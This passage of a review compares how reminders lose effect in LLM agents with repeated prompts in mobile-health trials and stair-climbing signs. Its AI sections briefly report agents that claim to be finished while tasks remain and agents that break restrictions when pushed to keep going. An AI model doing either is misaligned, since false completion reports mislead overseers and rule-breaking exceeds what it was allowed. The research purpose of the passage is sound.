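Repeating the anchor or the goal every 30 messages made little difference to either curve. The anchor had almost no room to improve, but repetition could have made it less effective and did not. This is weak evidence that a few repetitions over a hundred messages do not cause habituation.

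The near-maximum scores may also hide some fading, because an instruction can lose much of its influence before a model's answers change. The anchor did fade on a harder test, in which the researchers asked for output in four strict formats that the anchor had not demonstrated, such as a table with exact columns.

| Insertion | Correct format straight after insertion | Correct format about 100 messages later |
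|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Anchor | 95.0% | 85.4% |
| Unit conversions | 97.1% | 81.7% |

The anchor's effect on format, measured against the control, fell from 12.9 percentage points to 3.3. The same insertion can therefore seem permanent on one outcome and short-lived on another. The format effect is also less certain, because the average gain over both lags was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.073).

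### A model in which drift settles

If an agent drifts steadily further from its instructions, an overseer can only delay the decline. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue instead that drift settles at a level that reminders can lower. They define drift at turn t as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities of the tested model and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which receives the original goal and the same conversation. Their model of how it changes is

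D(t + 1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

Here g is the systematic tendency to drift or recover at the current level, η is bounded random noise, and δ is the reduction from a reminder, which is zero when there is none. The equilibrium D\* is the level at which the expected change is zero. To estimate it, the researchers fit a straight line to the changes between turns:

D(t + 1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t) + noise

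D\* = −a / b

If b is between −1 and 0, drift above D\* tends to fall gradually and drift below it tends to rise.

In the main experiment, language models played customers with fixed goals in simulated retail and airline conversations. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 restated the goal. The table shows averages over all turns. Another model scored alignment to the goal on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Model | Divergence without reminders | Divergence with reminders | Alignment without reminders | Alignment with reminders |
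|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

The reminders lowered divergence by 6% to 12% and raised alignment by about half a point or more. Divergence usually dropped right after a reminder but sometimes rose again later.

The fitted equilibria support the theory less well. Reminders lowered the estimated equilibrium from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B, although the paper describes the shift as consistently downward. For the 70B model, b was about −1, which random scatter around a constant average would produce even with no force pulling drift back. For the 8B model with reminders, b was −2.44. At that value, each deviation from D\* in the fitted equation would lead to a larger one in the opposite direction, so drift would never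 settle. Drift did not keep growing in these short conversations, but the data do not establish why.

### Equilibrium and fading in one example

Drift can have an equilibrium even if the effect of each reminder fades. Suppose drift has settled at 10, each reminder lowers it by 4, and a fifth of the remaining gap to 10 closes every turn. The first reminder takes effect at turn 1. This table uses these invented numbers to compare a single reminder with reminders every five turns.

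| Turn | One reminder | Every five turns, equal strength | Every five turns, each half as strong as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 7.8 | 8.6 |
| 11 | 9.6 | 4.3 | 7.9 |

After a single reminder, drift returns almost to 10 as the reminder's effect fades. Equal reminders every five turns eventually bring the average down to 6, even though each one fades at the same rate as the first. In the last column, each reminder has less effect than the one before, as it would with habituation, so drift climbs back towards 10. Dongre and colleagues gave only two reminders per conversation, too few to distinguish the last two columns.

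A theory of steadily growing drift predicts instead that, without reminders, the level would pass 10 and keep rising. The evidence is mixed. Drift levelled off early in the coding sessions that Ding and colleagues studied, but it continued to the end in a set of longer role-play conversations.

### Three reminders or five

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Leins, Haase and colleagues had four language models play a student with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Every four turns, model judges scored the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. A falling score meant the model was slipping out of the role. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 and was still falling at the end.

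The researchers compared a two-sentence reminder to stay in the role, a full copy of the role description, and an instruction, written by another model, that named the symptoms the student had stopped showing. After the first eight turns, the short reminder slowed the decline by 22% to 27%, the full description by 35% to 38%, and the tailored instruction by 87%. Waiting for a measured drop in symptoms before sending a reminder worked no better overall than a fixed schedule. The judges used the same list of symptoms that guided the tailored instruction, which may have inflated its advantage.

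The harness removed each reminder after one reply, so reminders could not pile up. On the standard schedule of three short reminders, the score fell by an average of 0.55 points in four-turn intervals that began with a reminder, compared with 4.77 in the others. The second figure includes the steep decline before the first reminder. Still, the scores moved in a sawtooth pattern, as expected if each reminder helped briefly and then faded.

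In separate runs with five reminders instead of three, the average decline per interval shrank only slightly, from 2.66 to 2.40 points for the short reminder and from 2.19 to 2.12 for the full description.

Five short reminders had less effect than the sawtooth would suggest, leaving a total decline of about 14.4 points. Judging by the control group, roughly eight of those points were lost before the first reminder. The remaining loss is about 1.3 points per interval with a reminder, compared with 0.55 on the standard schedule, so each reminder seems to have had less effect when reminders came one after another.

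That could be habituation, but the equilibrium model could also explain it. On the standard schedule, the score dropped in the interval before each later reminder, so there was more to recover than when every interval had a reminder. The difference is also small, and the researchers did not test it statistically.

### Reminders in a working coding agent

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes how reminders work in OPENDEV, an open-source coding agent. Bui found that agents began to neglect their initial instructions in sessions of more than about 15 tool calls. For example, an agent would stop running tests after its edits, or announce that it had finished while items remained on its to-do list.

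OPENDEV therefore sends a short reminder just before the step where the agent tends to go wrong. After each round of tool calls, the harness checks for eight situations, including a failed call that the agent has not retried, five or more file reads in a row, and an attempt to finish while tasks remain. If the agent tries to stop early, the reminder lists the unfinished tasks, and it appears as the newest message in the model's next prompt.

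The harness sends these reminders in the user role. Bui reports that reminders in the system role had less effect in early trials and suggests that models treat them as background. In four Claude models, Ding and colleagues' anchor scored 0.15 to 0.43 points higher as a user exchange near the question than the same identity text did in the system prompt. The two versions also differed in their distance from the question, so the role may not explain the higher scores.

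OPENDEV also limits repetition. It sends at most two reminders about unfinished tasks and three about recovering from an error, and some other reminders only once. If the agent still doesn't comply, the harness lets it proceed. Bui gives two reasons for these limits. A model learns to ignore a reminder that appears at every step, which would be habituation. Before the limits existed, some agents also had the opposite problem and got stuck in a loop of responding to the reminder itself.

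Bui reports little controlled measurement to support these design choices. The paper gives no success rates for runs with and without reminders, for reminders in the user and system roles, or for different reminder limits. It is a useful account of what one developer found workable, but it can't show that two reminders are better than four.

Other harnesses inject guidance on a schedule. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) describes one that gives the agent the elapsed time at 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of a run.

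Another option is to train the agent to work without reminders. In *OPRD*, Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026) first tested a small coding model on 200 tasks with and without reminders based on the latest tool result. With reminders, it made fewer errors of each of the four kinds they counted. They then trained a student model to imitate a teacher that could see reminders about the student's failed runs. Some reminders applied to the whole task, while the teacher saw others for only one decision, so that advice about one error would not affect unrelated steps. Working without reminders, the trained model made 222 errors, compared with 446 for the original model. The training also included successful runs and other coding examples, so the reminders account for only part of the improvement.

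### Repetition that adds unwanted actions

Repeated reminders can also make a model act when it should do nothing. *Omni-Life* (Hong, Shang et al., 2026) tested assistants that watch live video and should speak only when someone needs help. Reminding the models of their task raised the share of necessary interventions they made by up to 17 percentage points, but it also added about 4.6 responses per minute of video in which they should have stayed silent. The reminders seem to have made the models more likely to speak in general, without making them much better at judging when they should.

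*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) studied agents that are told to continue whenever they stop. It compared pairs of runs with and without this pressure to finish, and found 439 in which the agent broke a rule only under pressure. In half of these, the agent broke the rule before any repeated prompt, when it had seen only the initial instruction to complete the task. Repetition can therefore explain at most half of the added violations. Agents also made more tool calls under pressure (a median of 41, up from 22), which gave them more chances to break a rule.

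The content of the repeated message mattered here too. When the harness sent only a marker line, without telling the agent to continue, violations did not differ significantly from the runs without pressure in 23 of 24 comparisons. An interruption alone seems fairly harmless, but an instruction to keep going can lead an agent to violate a restriction.

### Separating fading, competition and habituation

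Guidance may lose its effect late in a session because it is far back in the context, because the text after it competes with it, or because the agent has habituated to repeated reminders. In an ordinary session with reminders, distance, competing text and habituation all increase together. McMillan's sessions had no reminders, which rules out habituation, but distance and competing text still increased together.

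The filler comparison in *ContextEcho* partly separates the effect of length from that of competing content. Real session text shifted the model's register more than filler of the same length, and text from unrelated sessions shifted it about as much as the session's own history. This suggests that competing content contributes to the shift, not just length. But the comparison was of the model's default register, and an inserted reminder may fade differently.

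To test for habituation, a researcher would keep the lag the same and vary the number of earlier reminders. Suppose every agent reaches step 40, and the researcher measures its behaviour at step 45. Some agents have received no reminders by step 40, while others have received one, three or seven. Within each group, half receive a reminder at step 40 and half do not. The effect of that reminder after n earlier ones is

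Eₙ(k) = P(target behaviour at step t + k, with n earlier reminders and one at step t) − P(target behaviour at step t + k, with n earlier reminders and none at step t)

Here, t is 40 and k is 5. If Eₙ shrinks as n grows, the agents are responding less to the repeated reminder. Without the second term, any remaining influence from earlier reminders would count as part of the new reminder's effect and could hide habituation.

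The earlier reminders would also change what the agents do before step 40, so the groups would no longer be in the same situation. The researcher could avoid this by adding different numbers of reminders to copies of one recorded run. Neutral messages would fill the remaining slots to keep the copies equal in length. She would need to do this with one run in which the agent complied and another in which it did not, because a history full of ignored reminders could itself make the model more likely to ignore the next one.

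Two further comparisons would test the other explanations. Varying k while keeping n fixed would show how quickly one reminder loses its effect. Keeping both fixed and replacing the text in between with filler, ordinary tool output or text that favours a different action would show how much competing text contributes to that loss.

The rate at which agents show the target behaviour should also be well away from 0% and 100%. If seven reminders had already raised compliance to 95%, an eighth could add at most five percentage points, and its small effect would look like habituation. Trials of phone prompts must rule out the same error.

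If Eₙ stayed level as n grew, an overseer could repeat a reminder whenever its effect faded, and limits like those in OPENDEV would mainly serve to prevent loops. If Eₙ fell quickly, it would be better to save reminders for the steps where a mistake would be hardest to undo.

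## Randomised trials of timed prompts to people

Health researchers have tested repeated prompts on people for more than a decade, mostly through phone apps that suggest a short walk or another healthy activity. A suggestion is unlikely to work if it arrives while someone is driving, and too many suggestions may lead people to ignore them or stop using the app.

### The parts of a just-in-time adaptive intervention

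Inbal Nahum-Shani and colleagues published a widely used framework for just-in-time adaptive interventions (JITAIs) in 2018. *Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions to Promote Behavioral Health*, a 2025 protocol for a systematic review, lists six elements of a JITAI. The table illustrates them with HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive adults to walk more.

| Element | Meaning | Example from HeartSteps |
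|---|---|---|
| Distal outcome | The long-term goal | Regular physical activity |
| Proximal outcome | The short-term change a prompt should produce | Steps in the next 30 minutes |
| Decision point | A time when the app may send a prompt | Five times a day, chosen by the user |
| Intervention options | What the app can do at that time | Suggest a walk, suggest a brief movement, or send nothing |
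| Tailoring variable | Information about the person that guides the choice | Whether the person is driving |
| Decision rule | How that information determines the choice | Send nothing to someone who is driving |

A decision point is only an opportunity to prompt, so an app can have many decision points and send few messages. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Behavior Change in Physiological Health Outcomes* (Fiedler, Bergmann and colleagues, 2024), a review of 45 studies, found intervals between decision points ranging from a minute to a day.

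The framework also describes the states in which a prompt should help. *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* summarises them as vulnerability (a risk of harm), opportunity (a chance for positive change) and receptivity (being able and willing to use the support). These can conflict, since someone under stress at work may need a breathing exercise but find it hard to stop for one.

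Researchers have to choose the period over which they measure the proximal outcome. Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* that the HeartSteps team chose 30 minutes because they thought 5 or even 15 minutes would give people too little time to act, and an hour would include too much unrelated walking. Success over that period doesn't guarantee progress towards the long-term goal, because a person who walks after a prompt may walk less later in the day.

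### The micro-randomised trial

A conventional trial, which gives an app to some people and withholds it from others, can show whether the app works as a whole, but not which prompts helped or when. In 2015, Klasnja and colleagues proposed the micro-randomised trial, which randomises whether each person gets a prompt at every decision point. Each participant then provides hundreds of moments with and without a prompt. *MCMTC* (Nahum-Shani, Dziak and Wetter, 2022) recommends this design for questions about timing when the relevant conditions change within days, hours or minutes.

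The quantity that the trial estimates is

β(t, s) = E[ Y(prompt at t) − Y(no prompt at t) | available at t, S = s ]

Here Y is the proximal outcome after decision point t, and E is an average over people. S is any set of features of the moment that the researchers choose, such as the day of the study or how active the person has just been. They can leave S out to estimate the average effect over all available moments. Randomisation makes the prompted and unprompted moments comparable on average.

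Suppose an app reaches 1,000 decision points across its users. At 200 of them the person is driving, so the app sends nothing. At the other 800, it sends a walking suggestion with probability 0.6. This table uses invented step counts for the 30 minutes after each decision point.

| State at the decision point | Prompted moments | Average steps | Unprompted moments | Average steps | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
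| Recently sedentary | 240 | 260 | 160 | 200 | 60 |
| Recently active | 240 | 320 | 160 | 300 | 20 |
| All available moments | 480 | 290 | 320 | 250 | 40 |
| Driving | 0 | – | 200 | 50 | Cannot be estimated |

The average effect is 40 steps, and it is larger for people who have been sitting still. If the researchers counted the driving moments as unprompted, the unprompted average would fall to 173 steps and the apparent effect would rise to 117. Comparing only available moments prevents this error.

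The estimate also depends on how often the app has already prompted people. Qian and colleagues call β a causal excursion effect because it measures the effect of a one-off departure from the trial's usual schedule. People who get four prompts a day may be so tired of them that one more has no effect, while the same prompt might work well for people who get one every other day. A fall in β during a trial is therefore evidence about that trial's schedule, and with less frequent prompts β might fall more slowly or not at all.

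### HeartSteps

The HeartSteps trial enrolled 44 adults for six weeks, and the main analysis covered 37 of them. At each of five daily decision points, the app suggested a walk of two to five minutes with probability 0.3, suggested a one- to two-minute movement to break up sitting with probability 0.3, and otherwise sent nothing. It sent no suggestions when the person seemed to be driving, was already walking or had switched them off. A wristband counted participants' steps.

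Averaged over the six weeks, a suggestion raised the number of steps in the next 30 minutes by 14%, or about 35 steps on top of an average of 253. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). With about three suggestions a day, people would take roughly 100 more steps daily if they didn't walk less at other times.

Most of this effect came early. Qian and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change over time and estimated that suggestions increased walking by 66% on the first day and 16% midway through the study, a statistically significant decline (p = 0.005). The line reaches zero after about four weeks and implies that suggestions reduced walking by about 21% on the last day. That reduction may reflect the assumption of a steady decline more than any real harm.

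*Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data* (Yu and Qian, 2024) reanalysed the trial with flexible curves. In the situations where suggestions worked, they were most effective during roughly the first 50 decision points, or ten days.

Walking suggestions raised the 30-minute step count by 24% on average (p = 0.02) and by 107% at the start of the study. Suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect on steps. Some of these were for movements such as stretching, which a step counter can miss, so people may have followed them without raising their step count.

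Yu and Qian also examined the steps minute by minute. People began to respond about 10 minutes after a suggestion, and the effect faded after 30 to 40 minutes. The table shows how the estimated effect on total steps depends on the period counted. Its 30-minute figure for walking differs slightly from the original 24%.

| Period after the suggestion | Effect of a walking suggestion | Effect of a suggestion to break up sitting |
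|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 22% (p = 0.029) | 2% (p = 0.848) |
| 40 minutes | 25% (p = 0.024) | 5% (p = 0.651) |
| 60 minutes | 14% (p = 0.174) | 0% (p = 0.995) |

If researchers had measured steps over a full hour, they could have concluded that walking suggestions did not work. This fading within the hour is separate from the decline over the six weeks. A short walk soon ends, so it would raise the step count only briefly even if people responded to every suggestion.

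Yu and Qian propose that people quickly became habituated to suggestions to break up sitting, but the evidence for this is weak. In their minute-by-minute analysis, these suggestions started with a larger effect than walking suggestions and lost it faster. Their analysis of total steps doesn't support the comparison of starting effects. Walking suggestions initially doubled the 30-minute total, while suggestions to break up sitting raised it by about 27%, which was not statistically significant. The minute-by-minute analysis may pick up brief movements that add little to the total, because it uses the logarithm of each minute's count, which gives relatively more weight to a few steps in an otherwise still minute.

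### Why the effect declined

*Advancing Understanding of Just-in-Time States for Supporting Physical Activity (Project JustWalk JITAI)* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) attributes the decline to a falling ratio of value to burden. At first, people find a suggestion more useful than annoying. Over weeks of similar messages, each one offers less that is new but still interrupts them, until the burden outweighs the value.

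Burden differs slightly from habituation as Qian and colleagues describe it, where people pay less attention to a repeated signal and may stop noticing it. A burdened person still notices the prompt but resents it. Either would produce the same drop in steps, so the HeartSteps data can't distinguish them.

Park and colleagues also propose that people recover between prompts, much as a neuron needs time before it can fire again. They point out that even late in HeartSteps, suggestions still increased walking on days when the app sent fewer than two. But the number of suggestions a person received depended partly on how often they were available. Someone available at all five decision points had a 9% chance of receiving fewer than two suggestions, while someone available at three had a 35% chance. Days with few suggestions were therefore more likely to include long drives or periods with suggestions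 switched off, and people may have responded differently on those days for reasons unrelated to rest.

Several other explanations fit the decline:

- **Novelty.** Participants received a new app and a new wristband at the same time. Their initial enthusiasm might have faded however many suggestions they received. Giving some people the wristband several weeks before their first suggestion would help to separate this from habituation.
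- **Changing availability.** The analysis includes only moments when people were available, about 80% of the total. If participants began to take regular walks, the app would have counted them as unavailable at those times, leaving moments when walking was harder. If irritated participants switched suggestions off, the remaining moments would be more favourable and would hide some of the decline.
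- **Unseen messages.** In pilot testing, people missed about one suggestion a day because their phones were in a bag or coat pocket. The trial measures the effect of sending a suggestion. That effect would fall if people checked their phones less often, even if they responded just as well to the suggestions they saw.
- **Learning.** Daily steps tended to rise over the six weeks. Park and colleagues suggest that people internalised the habit of walking. If they walked more without prompts, the difference between prompted and unprompted moments could shrink because the programme was succeeding.

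To test for learning, researchers need to examine the unprompted outcome as well as the difference between prompted and unprompted outcomes. If that difference shrinks, a steady unprompted step count would suggest that people have become less responsive to the prompts, while a rising count could mean that they need the prompts less.

Researchers usually try to limit the burden on participants when they design a trial. The HeartSteps team originally planned two suggestions a day, then raised this to three to allow for the ones people missed. BariFit, a later trial of an app for people who had had weight-loss surgery, scheduled an average of only 1.5 activity suggestions a day. It also randomised participants to have either a step goal every day or an occasional day without one. Randomising people to different schedules can show whether breaks help over the long term more directly than randomising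 individual prompts, which leaves every participant on the same schedule.

### Trials with a different pattern

*HabitWalk* (Baretta, Gillmann and colleagues, 2024) tested reminders in a programme meant to build a walking habit. In a preparatory week, each participant chose a daily cue, such as finishing lunch, and planned a 15-minute brisk walk after it. For the next 105 days, the app randomised two forms of support, each with a probability of 50%. One was a reminder shortly before the cue. The other was a morning task in which participants wrote a sentence committing themselves to the walk and rated its importance. On an average day, a quarter of participants received both and a quarter received neither.

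The researchers expected the effects on habit strength to decrease over time. They argued that this might explain why an earlier pooled analysis of ten trials found a modest overall benefit from habit programmes but no significant contribution from prompts and cues. If reminders help at first but then lose their effect, an average over a whole trial could miss the early benefit.

The paper's main finding about the two forms of support was that reminders and commitment seemed to strengthen the habit when people received both on the same day. The paper calls this result tentative, and the final sample had 24 people instead of the planned 34. The result suggests that a reminder's effect may depend on whether the person has recently decided that the action matters. How the habit grew also varied greatly from person to person, so an average curve would describe few of them well.

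Walking after the cue strengthened the habit, but a stronger habit did not make people more likely to walk after the cue. This is some evidence against the idea that reminders can start a habit that then sustains itself. However, the result may be due to how the data were collected, since habit strength came from a daily questionnaire and a walk counted only if the participant started a recording on the activity tracker.

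The effect of prompts on one outcome grew in the Active Family trial, reported in *A pilot effectiveness study of a just-in-time micro-randomized controlled trial* (Phillips, Bourke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sent 25 stay-at-home parents in Canada seven text messages a day for two weeks, each linking to questions about what the parent and their three- or four-year-old child were doing. If parent and child were both available, the parent had an equal chance of receiving an activity suggestion or nothing further. Both wore motion sensors, and the researchers compared their movement over the next hour with and without a suggestion.

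On average, the suggestions made no detectable difference to sitting, light activity or moderate-to-vigorous activity in either parents or children. All six effects were between −0.09 and 0.10 standard deviations, smaller than the 0.20 the trial was designed to detect. But the effect on parents' moderate-to-vigorous activity increased over the two weeks (p = 0.013).

This increase shows that a heavy schedule of prompts doesn't always produce an immediate decline. Two weeks is long enough to see a fall like the one in HeartSteps, where the fitted line drops from 66% to about 31% by day 14. However, an effect that rises but averages near zero implies the suggestions did little at first, or even reduced activity. If the researchers tested the trend for all six outcomes, one result at this level could also be due to chance.

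Parents in both conditions received a message and answered questions about their activity, which may itself have reminded them to move. The trial therefore measures the effect of adding a suggestion to those questions, and it can't show whether parents were becoming habituated to the messages themselves.

A longer trial in cardiac rehabilitation provides better evidence that prompts can still work after several months. HCPLive (2024) reports results for the 112 patients assigned to receive text messages over about six months. The messages were tailored to the time of day, day of the week, weather and time since enrolment. Among patients with an Apple Watch, the effect on steps in the hour after a message changed as follows:

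| Days since enrolment | Change in steps over the next hour |
|---|---|
| 1 to 30 | 10% (a trend, not a clear effect) |
| 31 to 120 | 1% (95% interval −4% to 5%) |
| 121 to 182 | 6% (95% interval 0% to 11%) |

HCPLive gives an interval of −1% to 0% for the first period, which must be an error because it excludes the estimate. The other two intervals overlap, so the apparent recovery after day 120 may be chance. Patients still wearing the watch then may also have been more motivated than those who had stopped. Even so, the estimates do not show a steady decline towards zero. Adapting the messages to the time since enrolment may have helped to keep them fresh, but the trial did not isolate that effect.

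*Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* (Fuchs, Brügger and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial under way in Switzerland that will examine whether the wording of a reminder affects how long it works. The researchers plan to recruit 200 adults and, for 28 days, remind them to photograph their meals. If someone has not yet logged a meal, the app randomly chooses a reminder about losing money, one about how consistently they have been logging, or a neutral one. Because all three options are reminders, the trial can show whether one wording loses its advantage over another, but not whether reminders in general stop working. The researchers expect to publish results in 2027.

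### The overall effect of JITAIs

The evidence is too weak to estimate reliably how well JITAIs work overall. Fiedler and colleagues rated most of the 45 studies they reviewed as weak in quality and described the results in words instead of combining them into one figure. They considered the most promising features to be frequent decision points, sensor data supplemented by user input, content that matched people's preferences and simple decision rules. They based this on comparisons between studies that also differed in their participants and outcomes. *Personalized interventions for behaviour change*, a 2024 review of 62 JITAIs, found that 71% of the studies aimed to assess whether the programme was feasible, acceptable or usable.

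A pooled figure would also need careful interpretation, because conventional and micro-randomised trials measure different effects. A conventional trial might compare average daily steps after six months in people with and without an app. A micro-randomised trial compares steps in the half-hour after a prompt among people who all have the app. Prompts could increase walking in that half-hour without raising average daily steps if people walked less later. An app with ineffective prompts could still raise average daily steps, because other features, such as a step counter or daily goal, might change people's behaviour.

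### Whether receptive moments are effective moments

Many researchers try to make prompts less burdensome by predicting when people will be receptive. *Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions* (Sahu, Sneh et al., 2025) divides receptivity into acceptance (opening or engaging with the prompt) and feasibility (being able and willing to do what it suggests). In earlier work it summarises, acceptance was up to 40% higher for prompts triggered by a person's context than for randomly timed ones. In another study it cites, people accepted 35% of context-tailored messages about overusing their phones, nearly three times the rate for random prompts.

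One study followed 70 students in India for two weeks in everyday life. Every hour during the day, an app asked what they were doing and whether they were with other people, then suggested a task such as a short walk, listening to music or calling a loved one. Location, time of day, battery level and recent phone use helped predict how they responded. Students were most likely to accept a suggestion in the evening, and they were more willing to do the task when they were walking or eating.

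The students only had to report whether they were willing to do each task, and the researchers did not record whether they followed through. The study therefore shows when students said yes, which may differ from when a prompt changed what they did. The researchers also excluded four people who had answered fewer than 20 notifications, so the results describe students who were at least somewhat responsive.

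The app used a learning algorithm that tried different tasks and increasingly chose those that had received favourable answers in similar situations. Its average score for acceptance and feasibility exceeded the researchers' baseline of 0.5 in every context. But the prompts always arrived at the same minute of each hour, so the algorithm learned only which task to suggest, and the results provide no direct evidence that adaptive timing works better.

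Even a record of what people do after a prompt can be misleading without a comparison to what they do when no prompt is sent. The effect of a prompt on walking is harder to predict than walking itself. In the invented example above, people took 320 steps after a prompt if they had recently been active and 260 if they had been sedentary. An app that timed its prompts based only on steps taken after earlier ones would end up targeting active people, although prompts added 20 steps for them and 60 for sedentary people.

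The HeartSteps results suggest that this distinction matters. Yu and Qian found that suggestions had more effect on people who had taken fewer than 56 steps in the previous half-hour, but in the student study, people who were already walking were among the most willing. The two studies had different tasks and participants, so these results don't contradict each other, but stated willingness may be a poor guide to when a prompt will change behaviour. The HeartSteps suggestions also worked on weekdays but had no detectable benefit at weekends, perhaps because weekday routines made it easier to respond.

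The JustWalk study tests the question more directly. Park and colleagues enrolled 48 inactive adults for about nine months, with up to four notifications a day. The app switched between rules for deciding when to send them, keeping each rule for at least four days. Under the full rule, a person had to meet three conditions:

- **Need:** they were behind on their daily step goal.
- **Opportunity:** an algorithm predicted at least an 80% chance that they would walk in the next three hours.
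- **Receptivity:** they had received no more than six notifications in the past 72 hours and had walked after at least half of them.

Other rules dropped either opportunity or receptivity, and one sent notifications at random half the time. Park and colleagues predicted that the full rule would work best and would gradually increase daily steps. The protocol contains no results.

Two features of the design could complicate the comparison. A prompt has little room to help someone who already has an 80% chance of walking, as the researchers acknowledge. The receptivity condition counts any walk within three hours of a notification as a response, including walks the person would have taken without it.

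The rules also send different numbers of notifications. Random sending averages two a day, while the full rule allows at most about two a day and blocks any that fail its other conditions. If the full rule does better, this could be because people receive fewer notifications and have more time to recover between them. Comparing it with equally few notifications sent at random times would show whether choosing receptive moments itself helps. The same question applies to any programme that times its prompts, but not to a sign beside a staircase, which is always in view.

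## Field studies of signs at the point of decision

Public health researchers call a sign beside a staircase a point-of-decision prompt, because people see it just as they choose between the stairs and the lift or escalator. *Choice architecture interventions to change physical activity and sedentary behavior* (Landais, Damman and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 53 studies of prompts, mostly posters, banners and floor stickers that encouraged people to take the stairs. Of the 50 that measured activity while the prompt was in place, 37 found an increase.

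In the usual design, observers or infrared counters record how many people take each route before the sign goes up, while it is up and sometimes after it is removed. The outcome is the share of passers-by who take the stairs. This method measures what thousands of people do at the moment of choice, and most of them don't know they are being counted.

A count of stair climbers does not track individuals. Suppose 1,000 commuters pass a staircase every day and 100 of them climb it. These could be the same 100 people each day, or each commuter could climb one day in ten. If a sign raises the count to 150, it may have turned 50 people into daily climbers or made everyone climb slightly more often. If the count is still 150 one month after the sign is removed, the people climbing may not be the ones who responded to it.

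The share also changes for reasons unrelated to the sign. Eves and Puig-Ribera (2019), in *Learnt effects of environmental cues on transport-related walking*, found that commuters used the escalator less when a station was busier. A comparison site without a sign helps rule out such causes, but few studies have one.

Landais and colleagues did not calculate a pooled effect, because the studies differed too much in design and measurement. Eves and Puig-Ribera give an unpublished weighted average of 5.2 percentage points for stations alone, based on 336,681 choices.

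### After the sign comes down

In 1980, Brownell and colleagues displayed a sign about heart health in a US shopping mall, train station and bus terminal for two weeks, removed it for two weeks, then displayed it for another two. The Community Guide's *Environmental and Policy Approaches to Increase Physical Activity*, a US evidence summary, reports that stair use rose from 6.3% to 14.4% overall. Repeating the display helps rule out other causes, such as a change in the weather, because they are unlikely to coincide with the sign twice. The summary combines the results of both displays, so it does not show whether the sign worked less well the second time.

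Brownell and colleagues then displayed the sign at a train station for two weeks. Stair use rose from 11.6% to 18.3%, but was no different from the original level three months after they removed the sign.

Bungum, Meacham and Truax (2007), in *The effects of signage and the physical environment on stair usage*, displayed signs in eight US buildings, including banks and a parking garage, also for two weeks. Four weeks after the signs were removed, stair use was still above its starting level. The test statistic for the increase was much smaller at the last count than at the second (10.1 against 39.3), which suggests that the effect had partly faded, although the statistic also depends on how many people were counted. This result is compatible with Brownell's, since an effect can last four weeks and be gone by three months.

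A study in a Scottish underground station is harder to reconcile with Brownell's. Blamey and colleagues displayed signs there for three weeks in the 1990s and doubled stair use from 8% to 16%. Twelve weeks after they removed the signs, stair use was still higher than before the signs went up. Brownell's effect did not last, although the two studies had similar settings, lengths of display and delays before the last count.

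The effect of posters depended on sex in a Berlin study by Müller-Riemenschneider, Nocon and colleagues (2010), *Promotion of Physical Activity Using Point-of-Decision Prompts in Berlin Underground Stations*. They put up the posters at three stations for eight weeks and counted passengers for one hour per station on each of four occasions.

| Count | Women taking the stairs (%) | Men taking the stairs (%) |
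|---|---|---|
| Before the posters | 18.9 | 29.6 |
| First week with posters | 31.9 | 28.4 |
| Fifth week with posters | 28.5 | 25.4 |
| Two weeks after removal | 31.5 | 27.7 |

The researchers suggest that the message may not have interested men, or that men had less room to improve because more of them already took the stairs. They also warn that the low first count for women could be a chance finding, since they had no comparison station. The later counts give this some support, because women used the stairs about as much at the end, without the posters, as in the first week with them. Only the first count was unusual. If about 30% of women had always taken the stairs, the posters had no effect on them.

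The Berlin researchers cite their own earlier review, in which seven of ten studies found an effect after removal. Landais and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of prompts that measured activity after removal, of which 12 found a lasting increase, three had mixed results and six found none. These counts do not distinguish large increases from barely significant ones, or follow-ups after a few days from those after months.

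*The Use of Point-of-Decision Prompts to Increase Stair Climbing in Singapore* (Sloan, Haaland and colleagues, 2013) included a comparison station, which was missing in Berlin. The researchers put banners on the fronts of the steps for four weeks. After adjusting for the number of trains and other factors, they estimated that the banners increased the number of climbers by 49%. Two weeks after the banners came down, the number was slightly below its original level.

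The raw count ended 8% lower than it began at the station with banners and 10% lower at the comparison station, so this drop does not show that the banners put people off. More likely, both stations had slightly fewer climbers by then and the banners had no lasting effect.

Sloan and colleagues suggest that four weeks was too short for commuters to form a habit, whereas the Berlin posters stayed up for eight. Landais and colleagues found some support for this in their wider set of studies, where interventions with lasting effects had run for 7.3 weeks on average, compared with 3.7 for those without. However, their comparison did not adjust for how soon after removal each study took its last count, and individual studies often don't fit the pattern.

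| Place | Weeks on display | Weeks from removal to last count | Stair use compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| US train station (Brownell) | 2 | About 13 | No different |
| Eight US buildings | 2 | 4 | Higher |
| Scottish underground station | 3 | 12 | Higher |
| Four US university buildings | 3 | 4 | Higher |
| Singapore station | 4 | 2 | Slightly lower |
| Three Berlin stations | 8 | 2 | Higher in women only |
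| UK shopping mall | 12 | 8 | Higher |

### Signs that stay up

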